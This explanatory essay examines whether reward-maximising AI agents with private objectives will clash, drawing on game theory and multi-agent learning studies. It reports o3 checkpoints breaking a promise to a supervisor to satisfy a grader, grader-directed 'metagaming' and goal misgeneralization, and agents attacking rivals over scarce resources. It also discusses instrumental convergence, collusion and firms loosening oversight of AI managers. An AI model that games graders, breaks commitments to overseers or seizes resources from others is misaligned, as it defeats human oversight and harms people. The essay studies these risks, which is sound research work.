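# Can reward-maximising AI systems coordinate peacefully? The argument from private objectives and the evidence

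## Rewards, private objectives and the kinds of games agents play

A reward-maximising AI system is one that its developers train, or its users instruct, to make some number as large as possible. The number usually measures something that matters to one party, such as a firm's profit, a player's score or the share of a user's tasks that get done. The system's principal is the party it acts for. A private objective counts only what happens to one agent or its principal. Such systems are starting to interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe groups of AI agents that already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders, and they expect similar groups in energy management and transport.

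Some argue that AI systems with private objectives will end up in conflict when they meet. Critics reply that self-interested agents can have good reasons to cooperate, that developers can design rewards that include other agents' interests, and that an agent with a limited objective has little to gain from fighting. Judging between these views requires some game theory, which describes the situations agents face, and some machine learning, which describes how agents come to behave as they do.

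### Learning from reward in company

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal description. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every car at a junction. The agent picks an action, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

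With several agents the same description becomes a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. An agent's reward belongs to it alone, but its size depends on what everybody did. Agent *i* looks for the policy that maximises its expected discounted sum of rewards:

*Jᵢ* = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

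Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards that agent *i* receives at each step, E is the average over chance events, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 100 if γ is 0.99. An agent with a high discount factor therefore has far more to lose from a bad future.

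This sum does not include the other agents' rewards unless a designer adds them, so it is a private objective in mathematical form. Designers can instead make the agents a team by giving them all the same reward function. But Du and colleagues note that when one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, a shared reward does not show which of them earned it. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they create games with many stable but poor outcomes.

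The simplest approach is to make each agent an independent learner, which learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A single learner in a fixed environment can provably find the best policy under certain conditions. But the environment is not fixed when the other agents are also learning, because each time one of them improves, the best reply to it may change.

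For this reason "the best policy" has no meaning until one says what the others are doing, and game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium instead. This is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected total by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Writing π* for the equilibrium policies and π₋ᵢ* for those of everyone except agent *i*, the condition is:

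*Jᵢ*(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ *Jᵢ*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent *i* and every alternative policy πᵢ

An equilibrium is a set of strategies that agents could settle on. Learning agents are not guaranteed to reach one, or to be better off if they do.

### Three small games

The smallest games have two players, two actions each and a single round. In the tables below, each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

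Suppose a pursuer wants to take the same path as an evader, and the evader wants to take a different one.

| | Evader goes left | Evader goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursuer goes left** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Pursuer goes right** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in every cell one of the players would rather have switched. But the players can also choose at random. If the evader goes left with probability *q*, the pursuer expects 2*q* − 1 from going left and 1 − 2*q* from going right. These are equal only when *q* is one half. At any other value the pursuer has a better side to choose, and the evader would then want to move away from it. The same reasoning applies to the pursuer's probabilities, so in the only equilibrium both players choose left or right with equal probability, and each expects 0. The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game,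 in which whatever one side gains the other loses. No outcome is better for both players than another, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

Now take two drivers who approach each other on an empty road.

| | Drive on the left | Drive on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive on the left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Drive on the right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game. It has three equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin and has an expected payoff of only one half. Both drivers do better under either convention than in a mismatch, and neither has any reason to wish the other harm.

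Agents can still fail to coordinate when they have learned different conventions. Hammond and colleagues tested two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which cars pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, whereas copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Weak ability does not explain the failures, because each copy had learned a good rule. More capable models with the same training and no chance to communicate would probably fail in the same way.

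The third game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the other player defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defection is better either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1. Both would have preferred mutual cooperation, at 3 each. Economists describe this with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the prisoner's dilemma three of the four cells lie on the frontier, and the equilibrium is the one that does not. (The calculation is for a single round. When the same players meet again and again, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation pay.)

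The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly align. It is also a social dilemma, a narrower category in which each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. According to Hammond and colleagues, the vast majority of real strategic encounters are mixed-motive.

In all three tables, each player considers only its own payoff, but the results are a stand-off, a shared convention and a loss for both. Whether two agents with private objectives will clash therefore also depends on how their payoffs are related.

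AI systems are easy to copy, which makes it easy to mistake identically worded objectives for common interests. If two copies of one model are each told to win the same contract for a different firm, their objectives read the same, but each copy prefers the outcome in which its own firm wins. Hammond and colleagues point out that a common-interest game requires identical preferences over outcomes, and two agents who both want a prize that only one can have do not meet that condition.

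### Competition, conflict and collusion

Competition, conflict and collusion need separate definitions because everyday language blurs them. Suppose two shops each hand their pricing to an AI agent. If the agents undercut each other, they are competing within accepted rules, and customers benefit. If one agent floods the other shop's website with traffic to knock it offline, that is conflict, because it uses resources to block, harm or overpower another agent. If the two settle on high prices together, they are colluding, because their cooperation harms people outside the group.

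Coordination requires less of agents than cooperation does. Agents coordinate when their actions fit together, as when the two shops' delivery robots use the loading bay at different hours. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, reserve the word cooperation for agents who look for ways to improve their joint welfare. Agents with different objectives coordinate peacefully when they settle on compatible actions without conflict, even if none of them cares how the others fare. Peaceful coordination can still have bad results, as when two fishing fleets empty a lake without getting in each other's way.

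Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by asking whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate, and how their objectives are related.

| | Cooperation is desirable | Cooperation is undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical objectives** | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| **Mixed objectives** | Conflict | Collusion |
| **Opposed objectives** | Does not arise | Collusion |

The drivers who pull to opposite sides are an example of miscoordination. The entry for opposed objectives is empty because players in a zero-sum game cannot jointly gain by cooperating. The table excludes failures caused by incompetence or security holes, which Hammond and colleagues treat separately, among the risk factors.

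They deliberately define "conflict" broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the Pareto frontier. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also the emptied lake and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Many of these cases involve no conflict in the narrower sense of costly action against another agent. An experiment in which agents over-harvest a common resource therefore shows that private objectives can waste value, but not that the agents would attack each other.

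Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' objectives themselves conflict with the desired outcome, and greater ability may make things worse. Aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough either, since agents that faithfully serve principals with diverging interests can still come into conflict.

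### Trained by reward, or pursuing reward

So far the agents have been maximisers by definition, meaning each always picks the action with the highest expected value of its objective. Whether a real system trained with reward behaves this way is a separate question.

The reward hypothesis, a well-known idea in reinforcement learning, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) quotes the hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook, but points out that researchers have also long used "goal" to mean a concrete accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon.

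In many common training methods, an algorithm outside the agent uses reward to adjust the agent's behaviour. It makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected, and less probable if they led to less. This procedure doesn't require the agent to represent reward, let alone aim at it. If some other feature of the environment always accompanied reward during training, the agent may have learned to pursue that feature.

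The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned exactly the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that more variety in training helps. Agents that had seen coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

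Language models are a harder case, because they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models come to aim to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Using checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, they fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required.

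A checkpoint from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue reward, as well as to behave in ways that happen to earn it. But the checkpoints had received no safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The tests concerned coding and honesty. On neutral questions of coding style, the trend was clear in some tests and mixed in others. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, not as a fixed trait.

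Figures from products in use are much lower, but they measure something different. A comment on the LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* cites reviews of "metagaming", meaning reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates don't measure how often models act on what they have learned about graders, because a model can do so without writing it down, and can also reason about a grader and then ignore it.

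How a reward-seeking agent treats other agents it meets will depend on what it believes graders reward. If past graders checked only whether the task got done, its objective is private in practice, whatever its developers intended.

### From games to language model agents

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps to pursue a goal someone has given it. Its objective is usually an instruction, such as a firm's standing orders, a user's request or, in an experiment, a description of a game and its points. That instruction need not mention the reward used to train the model. A model told to maximise its points may still share them, because it learned from human text and later training that sharing is what people do.

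A game-theoretic result applies to an agent to the extent that the payoffs in the table match what the agent actually pursues. The match is fairly close for a small network that has learned one game from scratch on that game's own reward, at least under conditions like those of its training. It is much looser for a language model that has only read the rules in a prompt, and the outcome then also depends on the model's earlier training and the prompt's wording.

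Earlier work had found that small networks, each learning from its own reward, tend to end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same happens with language models. They gave the game to several families of openly available models, removing its name and relabelling the actions A and B so that the models could not simply recite what they had read about it. All the models began with average rewards above the level of purely greedy play. As each trained against itself by reinforcement learning on its own reward, its average reward fell to that level.

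In two bargaining games, agents tried to take everything for themselves. In one, they learned to bid the maximum for every item, including items they valued less than the other side did. In the other, they told each other honestly how much the coins were worth to them, then proposed to keep all the coins.

Language models do have cooperative habits, but these did not survive direct training on a private reward. The small-network results are therefore some guide to how language models behave after such training, but a poor guide to how they behave when they have only been given an instruction. Most developers have not trained their agents in this way. Piche and colleagues observe that current practice treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Their own games had only two players, and the models' behaviour was sensitive to the required answer format, so the size of the effect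 in larger and messier settings is still unknown.

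## The argument that private objectives lead to conflict

In Piche and colleagues' bargaining games, language models that trained on their own reward learned to claim everything on the table. Several writers expect capable AI systems to treat each other this way in general. Put together, their reasons form an argument with four premises:

1. Capable AI systems maximise an objective.
2. The objective is private.
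3. The systems depend on the same scarce things, such as energy, computing power, money and customers.
4. A maximiser never has enough.

The conclusion is that such systems will end up in conflict when they meet.

Reinforcement learning produces some agents that pursue reward and others that pursue something else, so the claim that AI systems maximise reward is at best true of some systems. The claim that they have private objectives fits much of what developers plan to sell. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that a large share of humanity could soon have personal AI assistants, each acting for its own user. They warn that selfish agents could maximise their own utility at the expense of the wider group and learn to exploit weaknesses in how other agents behave.

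### Herders, chess robots and automated firms

The oldest version of the argument, Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), concerns a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with every other herder. Hardin puts the herder's gain at nearly +1 and the herder's share of the loss at a fraction of −1, so adding the animal looks worthwhile. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and one more animal earns its owner 1 but does 3 units of damage, spread evenly. The owner gains 0.7 overall, the other nine lose 2.7 between them, and the group loses 2. Every herder has the same incentive, so the herds keep growing.

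Hardin predicts ruin rather than fighting. In his account, wars and poaching come earlier and protect the pasture by keeping down the numbers of people and animals. He thinks people can prevent the ruin. He recommends private ownership for land, and taxes and laws for air and water, which are hard to fence. He calls this approach "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Some communities have managed without orders from above. The Wikipedia article *Tragedy of the commons* cites the economist Elinor Ostrom, whose book *Governing the Commons* describes local groups that kept a shared resource from collapsing by limiting their own use of it.

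Another version of the argument starts from what a single agent needs. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to get both. Its utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, gives no weight to anyone else, so nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks. Omohundro (2008) had earlier written that without special precautions, such a robot would try to acquire resources with no regard for other people's safety.

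When others hold resources, Omohundro expects these systems to obtain them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". An agent that cares only about chess will trade only when trading gets it more resources for less effort than the other methods. Omohundro proposes giving the systems cooperative goals and constraining them with laws and enforcement, much as human societies do with sociopaths.

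In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalises the chess example into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. If he is right, two systems with unrelated goals, one calculating digits of pi and the other making paperclips, could still try to acquire the same electricity. The thesis is the main support for the premise that AI systems will depend on the same scarce resources.

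Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, attributes the pressure to market competition instead. In his main story, firms adopt AI tools that manage staff and make business decisions. Firms that hold back become less competitive, so almost all firms automate. The automated firms trade with one another faster than people can follow. At first they sell people plentiful cheap goods, but eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

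Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate to keep up with the firms. Countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind other economies. The ending is the same each time because the competitive pressure remains no matter who takes each step. The stories are thought experiments and don't show how likely such an outcome is.

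Critch borrows from the essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote about an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans and gradually come to disregard human values. Alexander also popularised the name "Moloch", after a god to whom people sacrificed children, for situations where competition pushes everyone to give up something they all value. The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger applies the same idea to races between AI companies and between states. These writers mostly describe competitors who harm themselves and bystanders, without necessarily attacking each other.

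### From private to zero-sum

Agents with private objectives, meaning that none cares about the others, are not necessarily in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain must be another's loss. A game is zero-sum only if the agents' payoffs always add up to a fixed total, and that doesn't depend on whether each agent takes the others' payoffs into account.

Some private objectives are independent of each other. An AI tutor in Lima and an irrigation controller in Kent can both maximise their rewards for years without affecting each other. Game theory is of little use in such cases, since each agent faces a separate decision problem.

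Many other cases are mixed-motive. Tomašev and colleagues describe two assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant can give way in return for a payment in a virtual currency, which it later spends on something that matters more to its user. Suppose the booking is worth 60 to one user and 100 to the other. If the assistants race for it and each has an even chance, their users can expect 30 and 50. If the second assistant gets the booking and pays the first 40, the users get 40 and 60. Both assistants therefore prefer the deal, even though their objectives are purely private.

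For a game to be zero-sum, either the total must also be fixed or the agents must care about relative standing. The total is fixed when two agents each maximise their own firm's share of a market that only those two firms supply, because the shares always add up to 100%. Agents care about relative standing if, for example, agent 1 maximises its profit minus its rival's, *x*₁ − *x*₂, and agent 2 maximises *x*₂ − *x*₁. These payoffs always add up to zero, and a deal that earned each firm an extra million would leave both unchanged.

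Strictly speaking, an objective about relative standing isn't private, because it gives weight to what happens to the other agent. The weight is just negative. The size of that weight matters too. Let each agent value its own profit and subtract *a* times its rival's. The two payoffs then add up to

(*x*₁ − *a* *x*₂) + (*x*₂ − *a* *x*₁) = (1 − *a*)(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

If joint profit can change, this total is constant only when *a* is 1. The game is therefore zero-sum only if a loss to the rival firm raises each agent's payoff as much as an equal gain to its own firm. An agent with a private objective has an *a* of 0. Even when *a* is one half, a deal that adds 2 to each firm's profit raises each agent's payoff by 1.

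Fixed totals are also less common than they seem. If two agents dispute a prize worth 10 and a fight would destroy 4 of it, their expected winnings from fighting add up to only 6, so some division of the 10 leaves both better off. With three or more agents, two can gain together at the expense of a third, so agents have reasons to look for partners even when the total is fixed.

The arms race is a good test because people often think of it as pure rivalry. Hardin opened his article by quoting two writers on nuclear war, who observed that both sides were gaining military power while their national security declined. In a zero-sum contest over security, one side would have gained what the other lost.

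### A pasture with ten users

In a small game based on the pasture, ten or more agents, each acting for a different owner, choose whether to send a herd to graze. If *x* agents send one, each of them earns 10 − *x*, and the others earn 0.

| Agents using the pasture | Each user earns | Total earned | Loss that the last arrival causes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 2 |
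| 5 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each arrival lowers the earnings of every agent already there by 1. Agent number *x* therefore gains 10 − *x* and costs the others *x* − 1 in total, which changes the group's earnings by

(10 − *x*) − (*x* − 1) = 11 − 2*x*

The total rises with each agent up to the fifth and falls with each one from the sixth onwards, so the best total is 25, with five users. But a private maximiser considers only its own payoff, 10 − *x*, which is still above zero when nine agents are grazing. A tenth would earn nothing, so it has no reason to enter, and none of the nine gains by leaving. Nine users is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a total of 9.

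Each of these agents wants only one place on the pasture, so none is insatiable. The waste comes from private objectives and shared costs, so it would occur even if the premise that a maximiser never has enough were false. In this example, agents stop entering once there is nothing left to gain, contrary to Hardin's claim that the herder must keep adding animals without limit. By then, most of the pasture's value has been lost.

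If four agents were sent away, they would each lose 1, while the five who stayed would each gain 4. The five would gain 20 in total, so they could easily compensate the four for their combined loss of 4. Ten agents could also take turns, with five grazing each season. Each would then average 2.5 per season, whereas under open access nobody earns more than 1.

A fee would also work. If each user pays 4.5 per season, the fifth agent still keeps 0.5 but a sixth would lose 0.5, so five agents enter. The fees total 22.5, or 2.25 for each of the ten agents if shared equally. Agents outside the pasture then end up with 2.25 and those grazing with 2.75. Every agent does better than under open access, so ten private maximisers would all vote for the fee, which is the kind of agreed coercion Hardin had in mind.

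They would also all have an incentive to cheat. Under the rota, an agent whose turn had not come could graze as the sixth user and earn 4 instead of 0. If every agent did this, all ten would graze and earn nothing. The pasture is therefore a social dilemma. It is far from a zero-sum game, since total earnings range from 0 to 25.

### When an agent would rather remove its rivals

Crowding in the pasture can turn the social dilemma into conflict in the narrow sense, because it gives agents a motive to attack each other. With nine users, each earns 1. An agent that drove out the other eight would earn 9, and five agents that together kept out the other four would earn 5 each.

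According to a summary of Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), an AI system deciding whether to attack should mainly compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from an attack that might fail. Suppose an agent that tries to seize the whole pasture earns 9 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that fighting causes no other losses. If it would otherwise earn 1 on the crowded pasture, it should attack when its chance of success is above about 11%. If it would otherwise average 2.5 under the rota, it needs a chance above about 28%. A good agreement therefore makes attacking less attractive even to an agent that cares nothing for the others, and any damage from the fight raises the required chance further.

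The premise that a maximiser never has enough would matter most here, because an agent that always wants more has a standing reason to look at what its rivals hold. Bostrom's case for the premise allows for diminishing returns. Once technology makes expansion cheap, even a slight benefit from extra resources is worth the cost. He gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use further resources to check that it had counted correctly, then to check again, and so on for as long as no other action had a higher expected value. (Designers might set limits on effort or time as well as on the number of paperclips, which would change this result.)

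But Bostrom makes this case for a singleton, an agent so powerful that it has no serious rival. He says that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more, and that his thesis may need qualifying because of strategic considerations nobody fully understands. This is a problem for the four-premise argument, which uses unlimited appetite to predict what happens when several capable systems meet. Bostrom's reasoning better supports a different worry, that a much stronger agent will take what it wants from weaker ones, including humans.

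The claim that almost any goal calls for more resources is also disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask how a rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance and preserve the agent's desires, but he does not find that such an agent is more likely than not to acquire resources. A critic has objected that none of the actions in Gallow's models resemble acquiring resources for later use. The dispute matters less for systems that businesses use, because their goals are not random. An agent told to raise profit needs money and customers, whether or not agents in general need resources.

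### Does maximising reward teach agents to get along?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a reinforcement learning paper, offers a more hopeful view of maximisers. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that acts only to satisfy its hunger needs to perceive nuts, remember where it hid them and plan ahead, and it also needs social intelligence. On this view, an agent that keeps learning to earn more reward will also learn to deal with the other agents around it.

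If this is right, nobody needs to build in a separate capacity for getting along. Silver and colleagues mention pacifying an angry aggressor as a skill a reward-maximiser could acquire. They also imagine a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and so learns to encourage young children to make less mess. Since fights are damaging, a capable maximiser has a reason to become good at avoiding them.

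The squirrel, however, uses its social intelligence to bluff about where its nuts are. Social skills include deception and threats, and an agent will learn whichever skills earn it reward. Silver and colleagues may be right that reward can produce social ability, but it doesn't follow that agents will use it peacefully. One of their main pieces of evidence is AlphaZero, which mastered Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Because Go is a zero-sum game, AlphaZero's success shows how well reward can teach an agent to beat an opponent, but it gives little evidence about whether reward can teach agents to share a pasture.

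Critics have also attacked the hypothesis itself. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that maximising reward can explain social intelligence, language, learning and several other abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept much of the hypothesis but object to representing reward as a single number. They argue that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. An agent in a competitive setting has to weigh its main goals against the effect of its actions on its opponents' later choices, while agents in a cooperative setting need a lasting compromise among different needs that all of them can accept.

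Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot select every reasonable compromise. For example, an assistant that serves two users might have three options, which give the users benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the assistant puts weight *w* on the first user and 1 − *w* on the second, the options score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. At least one of the first two options always scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights will select (4, 4), even if both users think it the fairest.

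This limits what adding objectives up can achieve, but it doesn't rule out every single-number reward. A designer could reward the assistant according to how well the worse-off user does, and it would choose (4, 4). Vamplew and colleagues point out that even a single-number reward that isn't a sum can't capture some preferences, such as a strict ranking in which no amount of a lesser good makes up for any loss of a greater one.

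Whether agents come into conflict depends more on whose interests their rewards include than on how many separate rewards each agent has. An agent with separate rewards for its owner's profit, speed and reputation still has a private objective. Adding objectives can also make agreement harder to reach. Vamplew and colleagues note that single-objective games of the kind shown in a payoff table always have at least one Nash equilibrium, whereas multi-objective versions may have none.

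The two sides also differ over trust. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent may need to persuade another while preserving their long-term relationship, and that the sophisticated language this requires is more likely to come from several objectives than from one. A single-number agent can value the relationship too, but it will behave well only as long as it expects more reward from keeping it. Bostrom warns that an agent which cooperates for instrumental reasons could turn on people as soon as it expected to do better by harming them. Piche and colleagues also found evidence against the hopeful view, since training on private reward eroded the cooperative habits their models started with.

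### Agents that serve their principals faithfully

Much research on AI safety aims at alignment, which here means getting a system to do what its developer or user wants. Aligned systems can still fight when the interests of the people they serve partly conflict. Suppose that every herd owner on the crowded pasture hires a perfectly aligned AI agent and asks it to earn as much as it can. Nine agents will enter and each will earn 1, exactly as before, even though they have made no mistake about what their owners want.

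Aligning agents with their owners helps prevent conflict to the extent that the owners care about one another. If an owner would rather earn a little less than ruin a neighbour, an agent aligned with all of the owner's values does not have a private objective and will hold back, but an agent that follows only the instruction to maximise earnings will not hold back. Delegation can make conflict more likely when the instruction is narrower than the owner's values.

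Even shared values may not be enough to prevent conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense both were aligned with human values. They still came close to nuclear war because they nearly failed to reach a bargain.

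Greater intelligence does not always remove the difficulty, because two agents can both want a deal but disagree about which one. Suppose two agents get nothing unless they attend the same concert. Stravinsky is worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, while Bach is worth 2 to each, so Stravinsky gives the larger total and Bach the more equal split. If one agent insists on the largest total and the other on equality, they go to different concerts and both get nothing. The Center argues that systems from independent developers are especially likely to have such incompatible rules, because each system will have learned to deal with partners like those it met in training.

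Critch makes the related claim that aligning individual AI systems or companies would not be enough to stop the process he describes. One objection is that the automated firms in his story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because a manager that served its shareholders would not value production for its own sake and would work hard to secure food and water if those ran short.

One possible reply is that faithful managers could reach the same outcome in small steps. For example, regularly consulting the board slows a firm down, so the board might tell its AI manager to check in less often, and the manager would obey. Every board would prefer that all firms slowed down together, but none wants to be the only one that does. This explains well how firms could lose oversight of their AI systems, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how they would let people run out of water.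 By that point, each firm's owners would have an overwhelming reason to intervene, provided they still could.

Agents that serve their users faithfully also get uneven results. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that when AI assistants negotiate with each other, the more capable ones get better deals for their users. They conclude that aligning an agent in isolation is no longer realistic once it has to deal with agents acting for other people. Someone then has to decide how agents should act when their users' interests compete, and no single user can make that decision.

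### The argument that survives

Without the step from private to zero-sum, and without the claim that every maximiser has an endless appetite, a more modest argument remains:

1. Some capable AI systems will pursue private objectives, because firms, states and individuals will deploy them for that purpose.
2. Some of these systems will share resources or markets in which each one keeps the gains from its own actions while others bear part of the cost.
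3. Unless agreements, prices, repeated dealings or a different design change the payoffs, each system will do better by taking more than is best for the group.
4. The systems will then tend to reach outcomes that are worse for all of them than others within reach.

This argument describes a social dilemma, and none of its premises requires a system to be hostile or insatiable. Conflict in the narrow sense requires a further condition, such as agents caring about relative standing, one agent being able to drive out its rivals at little loss to itself, or the agents failing to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. In the pasture example those gains are large, because overuse wastes 16 of the 25 units available. Agents with private objectives have their own reasons to recover them.

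## Shared resources: what independent learners do

A herder on the crowded pasture would earn more by driving the others out. To test whether learning agents would discover this and act on it, researchers have given them private rewards and a shared resource, then varied how plentiful the resource is. Early experiments used small neural networks that learned one game from scratch, while newer ones use language models that work from written instructions.

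### Apples and wolves

The best-known early experiments are in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which used two simple video games for pairs of independent learners. In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set delay. The players can also fire a beam, and a player that takes two hits drops out of the game for a set time. Removing a rival earns no reward in itself, so the only reason to do it is to get more apples.

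Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long time-outs lasted, trained the players for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired. Players fired more often when apples grew back slowly or time-outs were long.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a player can pick at most one apple every 4 steps, and apples grow back at the same rate. Over 40 steps, two players who share get 5 apples each, while a player who has just knocked out its rival for 40 steps gets 10. A longer time-out would make the gain larger. But if apples grow back twice as fast, each player gets 10 with or without a rival, so firing only wastes time, even though the players' rewards are just as private as before.

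In Gathering, patience made the players more aggressive. Those with a higher discount factor fired more, probably because aiming takes time now and the extra apples from removing a rival come later. People often expect concern for the future to favour cooperation instead.

Leibo and colleagues also matched aggressive players against peaceful ones and averaged the scores. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive players take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never has the apples to itself.

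In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the qualifying distance was longer. Some learned to find each other before hunting, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

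Larger neural networks made players more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra capacity helped players learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder than picking apples, which a player can do almost without regard to the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination.

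This result counts against any general rule that more capable agents fight more, or that they fight less. But the networks had only 32 units in each of two hidden layers by default, which limited what they could learn. A system that could easily learn both behaviours would presumably adopt the one that earned more reward. In Gathering, that is aggression when apples are scarce.

### A supply that agents can destroy

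In Gathering, apples always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) makes regrowth depend on how many apples remain. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step. With one or two apples nearby, the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the game resets after about 1,000 steps. In this game, one hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

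An agent on its own learned to harvest without ruining the supply. Groups went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. For roughly the first 900 games, agents wandered about, collected plenty of apples and learned not to tag each other with the beam. They then became so good at harvesting that, at the low point, they emptied the map about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. After about 1,500 games, some agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves. Agents later began tagging when apples were more plentiful too, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

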